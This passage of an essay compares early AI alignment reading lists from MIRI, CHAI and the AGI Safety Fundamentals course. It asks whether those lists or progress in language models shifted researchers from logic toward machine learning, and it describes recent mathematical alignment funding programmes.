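Many of the titles would have been familiar to MIRI's readers. The bibliography includes Boolos and Burgess's logic textbook, Enderton's introduction to logic and MIRI's agent foundations agenda. It gives top priority to only one item in its category on foundational work, the shorter version of *Logical Induction*. The main difference is what a beginner would study first.

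| | MIRI's guide, November 2014 | CHAI's bibliography, about 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Set theory, then computability and logic | Machine learning |
| Machine-learning textbooks | None | Several, including *Deep Learning* and an introduction to reinforcement learning |
| Logic | Half of the core books | Second priority or lower |
| Experiments on trained systems | None | Many, on image recognition, Atari games and Go |
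| MIRI's theory | The main subject | One category among 14 |

Even under "Theoretical Background", the two top-priority items are Andrew Ng's notes and online lectures on machine learning. The category on robustness gives top priority to "Concrete Problems", MIRI's machine-learning agenda and a 2013 paper showing that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify it. The list therefore recommended both an experiment and a theoretical agenda for the same problem.

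CHAI's compilers wrote that their categories were not meant to be "mutually exclusive or hierarchical". A student who still used the priority ratings to rank them would have put machine learning above logic.

The AGI Safety Fundamentals course reached many more people from 2021. Richard Ngo wrote its original curriculum, and small groups discussed the readings each week with a facilitator. Most of the technical material was about trained systems: how they might learn the wrong goal, how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and how to interpret neural networks. Agent foundations was a much smaller topic. Participants didn't have to work through a logic textbook, and they didn't have to study alone, as Soares had when he lost many hours.

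The course therefore removed two possible filters at once. If its graduates were less mathematical than MIRI's recruits, the easier mathematics and the company of other students could each explain the difference. If they regarded experiments as alignment research, the course may have taught them to, since they had spent weeks reading about experiments described that way.

### The reading or the language models

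The difference in dates complicates this comparison. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write convincing prose, in 2020, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Participants in the course could see that neural networks were becoming more general, while Soares's first readers had to guess whether they would. Even someone with no syllabus might have moved from logic to machine learning between 2014 and 2022.

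CHAI's bibliography is more useful here because it came before large language models. It shows that a safety organisation could combine mathematics and machine learning in 2016, the same year MIRI published its own machine-learning agenda. The change of outlook had begun before GPT-3, so language models can't fully explain it.

When reading lists and their readers both respond to the same events, their agreement is weak evidence that the lists influenced the readers. CHAI's compilers recommended papers on image recognition, Atari and Go because, they explained, existing methods had already produced surprising results that "should inform what we think is possible" for future systems. Progress in machine learning had changed the list, and presumably also changed the minds of people who never saw it.

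The fairest comparison would be between people who started in the same year with different reading lists. The MIRI and CHAI interns who attended a workshop together in July 2018 would have been suitable, because they had access to the same news about AI and were close enough in age and interests for a difference in their opinions to be informative. A researcher would still need to know what they believed when they applied, since students who preferred theorems had good reason to choose MIRI.

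None of the surveys or counts records which textbooks anyone read, what they thought alignment meant beforehand, or whether they tried the mathematics and gave up. None includes a direct question about whether machine-learning safety is alignment. A questionnaire covering those four points, sent to a few hundred people who joined between 2012 and 2018, would have been more informative about both claims than all the figures above.

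### Mathematicians return

Organisations have recently begun recruiting mathematicians again. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that started with about £15 million. It invited proposals from researchers in complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cryptography, as well as machine learning and cognitive science. Many of these researchers, like the mathematicians Muehlhauser hoped to attract in 2012, had never worked on AI safety.

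The project's organisers want theory that applies to learning systems. One example is complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. A researcher can use it to ask whether a judge with limited time could reliably pick the honest side in a debate between two much more capable AIs. A proof would depend on assumptions about how the AIs behave, and experimenters could test whether trained models satisfy them. In MIRI's early work on trust between AIs, there was no trained system to test.

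Iliad, which runs conferences and other programmes for mathematical alignment research, has stayed closer to MIRI's subject. Its first conference, in 2024, covered agent foundations alongside singular learning theory and computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that researchers have used to explain the internal activity of neural networks.

These programmes suggest that mathematical people need not dismiss machine learning. They recruit for mathematical ability, much as MIRI did, but they present neural networks as something to explain. Their recruits have also seen what language models can do, so if they view experiments more favourably, the presentation may not be the reason. The organisers could learn more by asking applicants now what they count as alignment, then asking the same people, including any who leave, again in two years.
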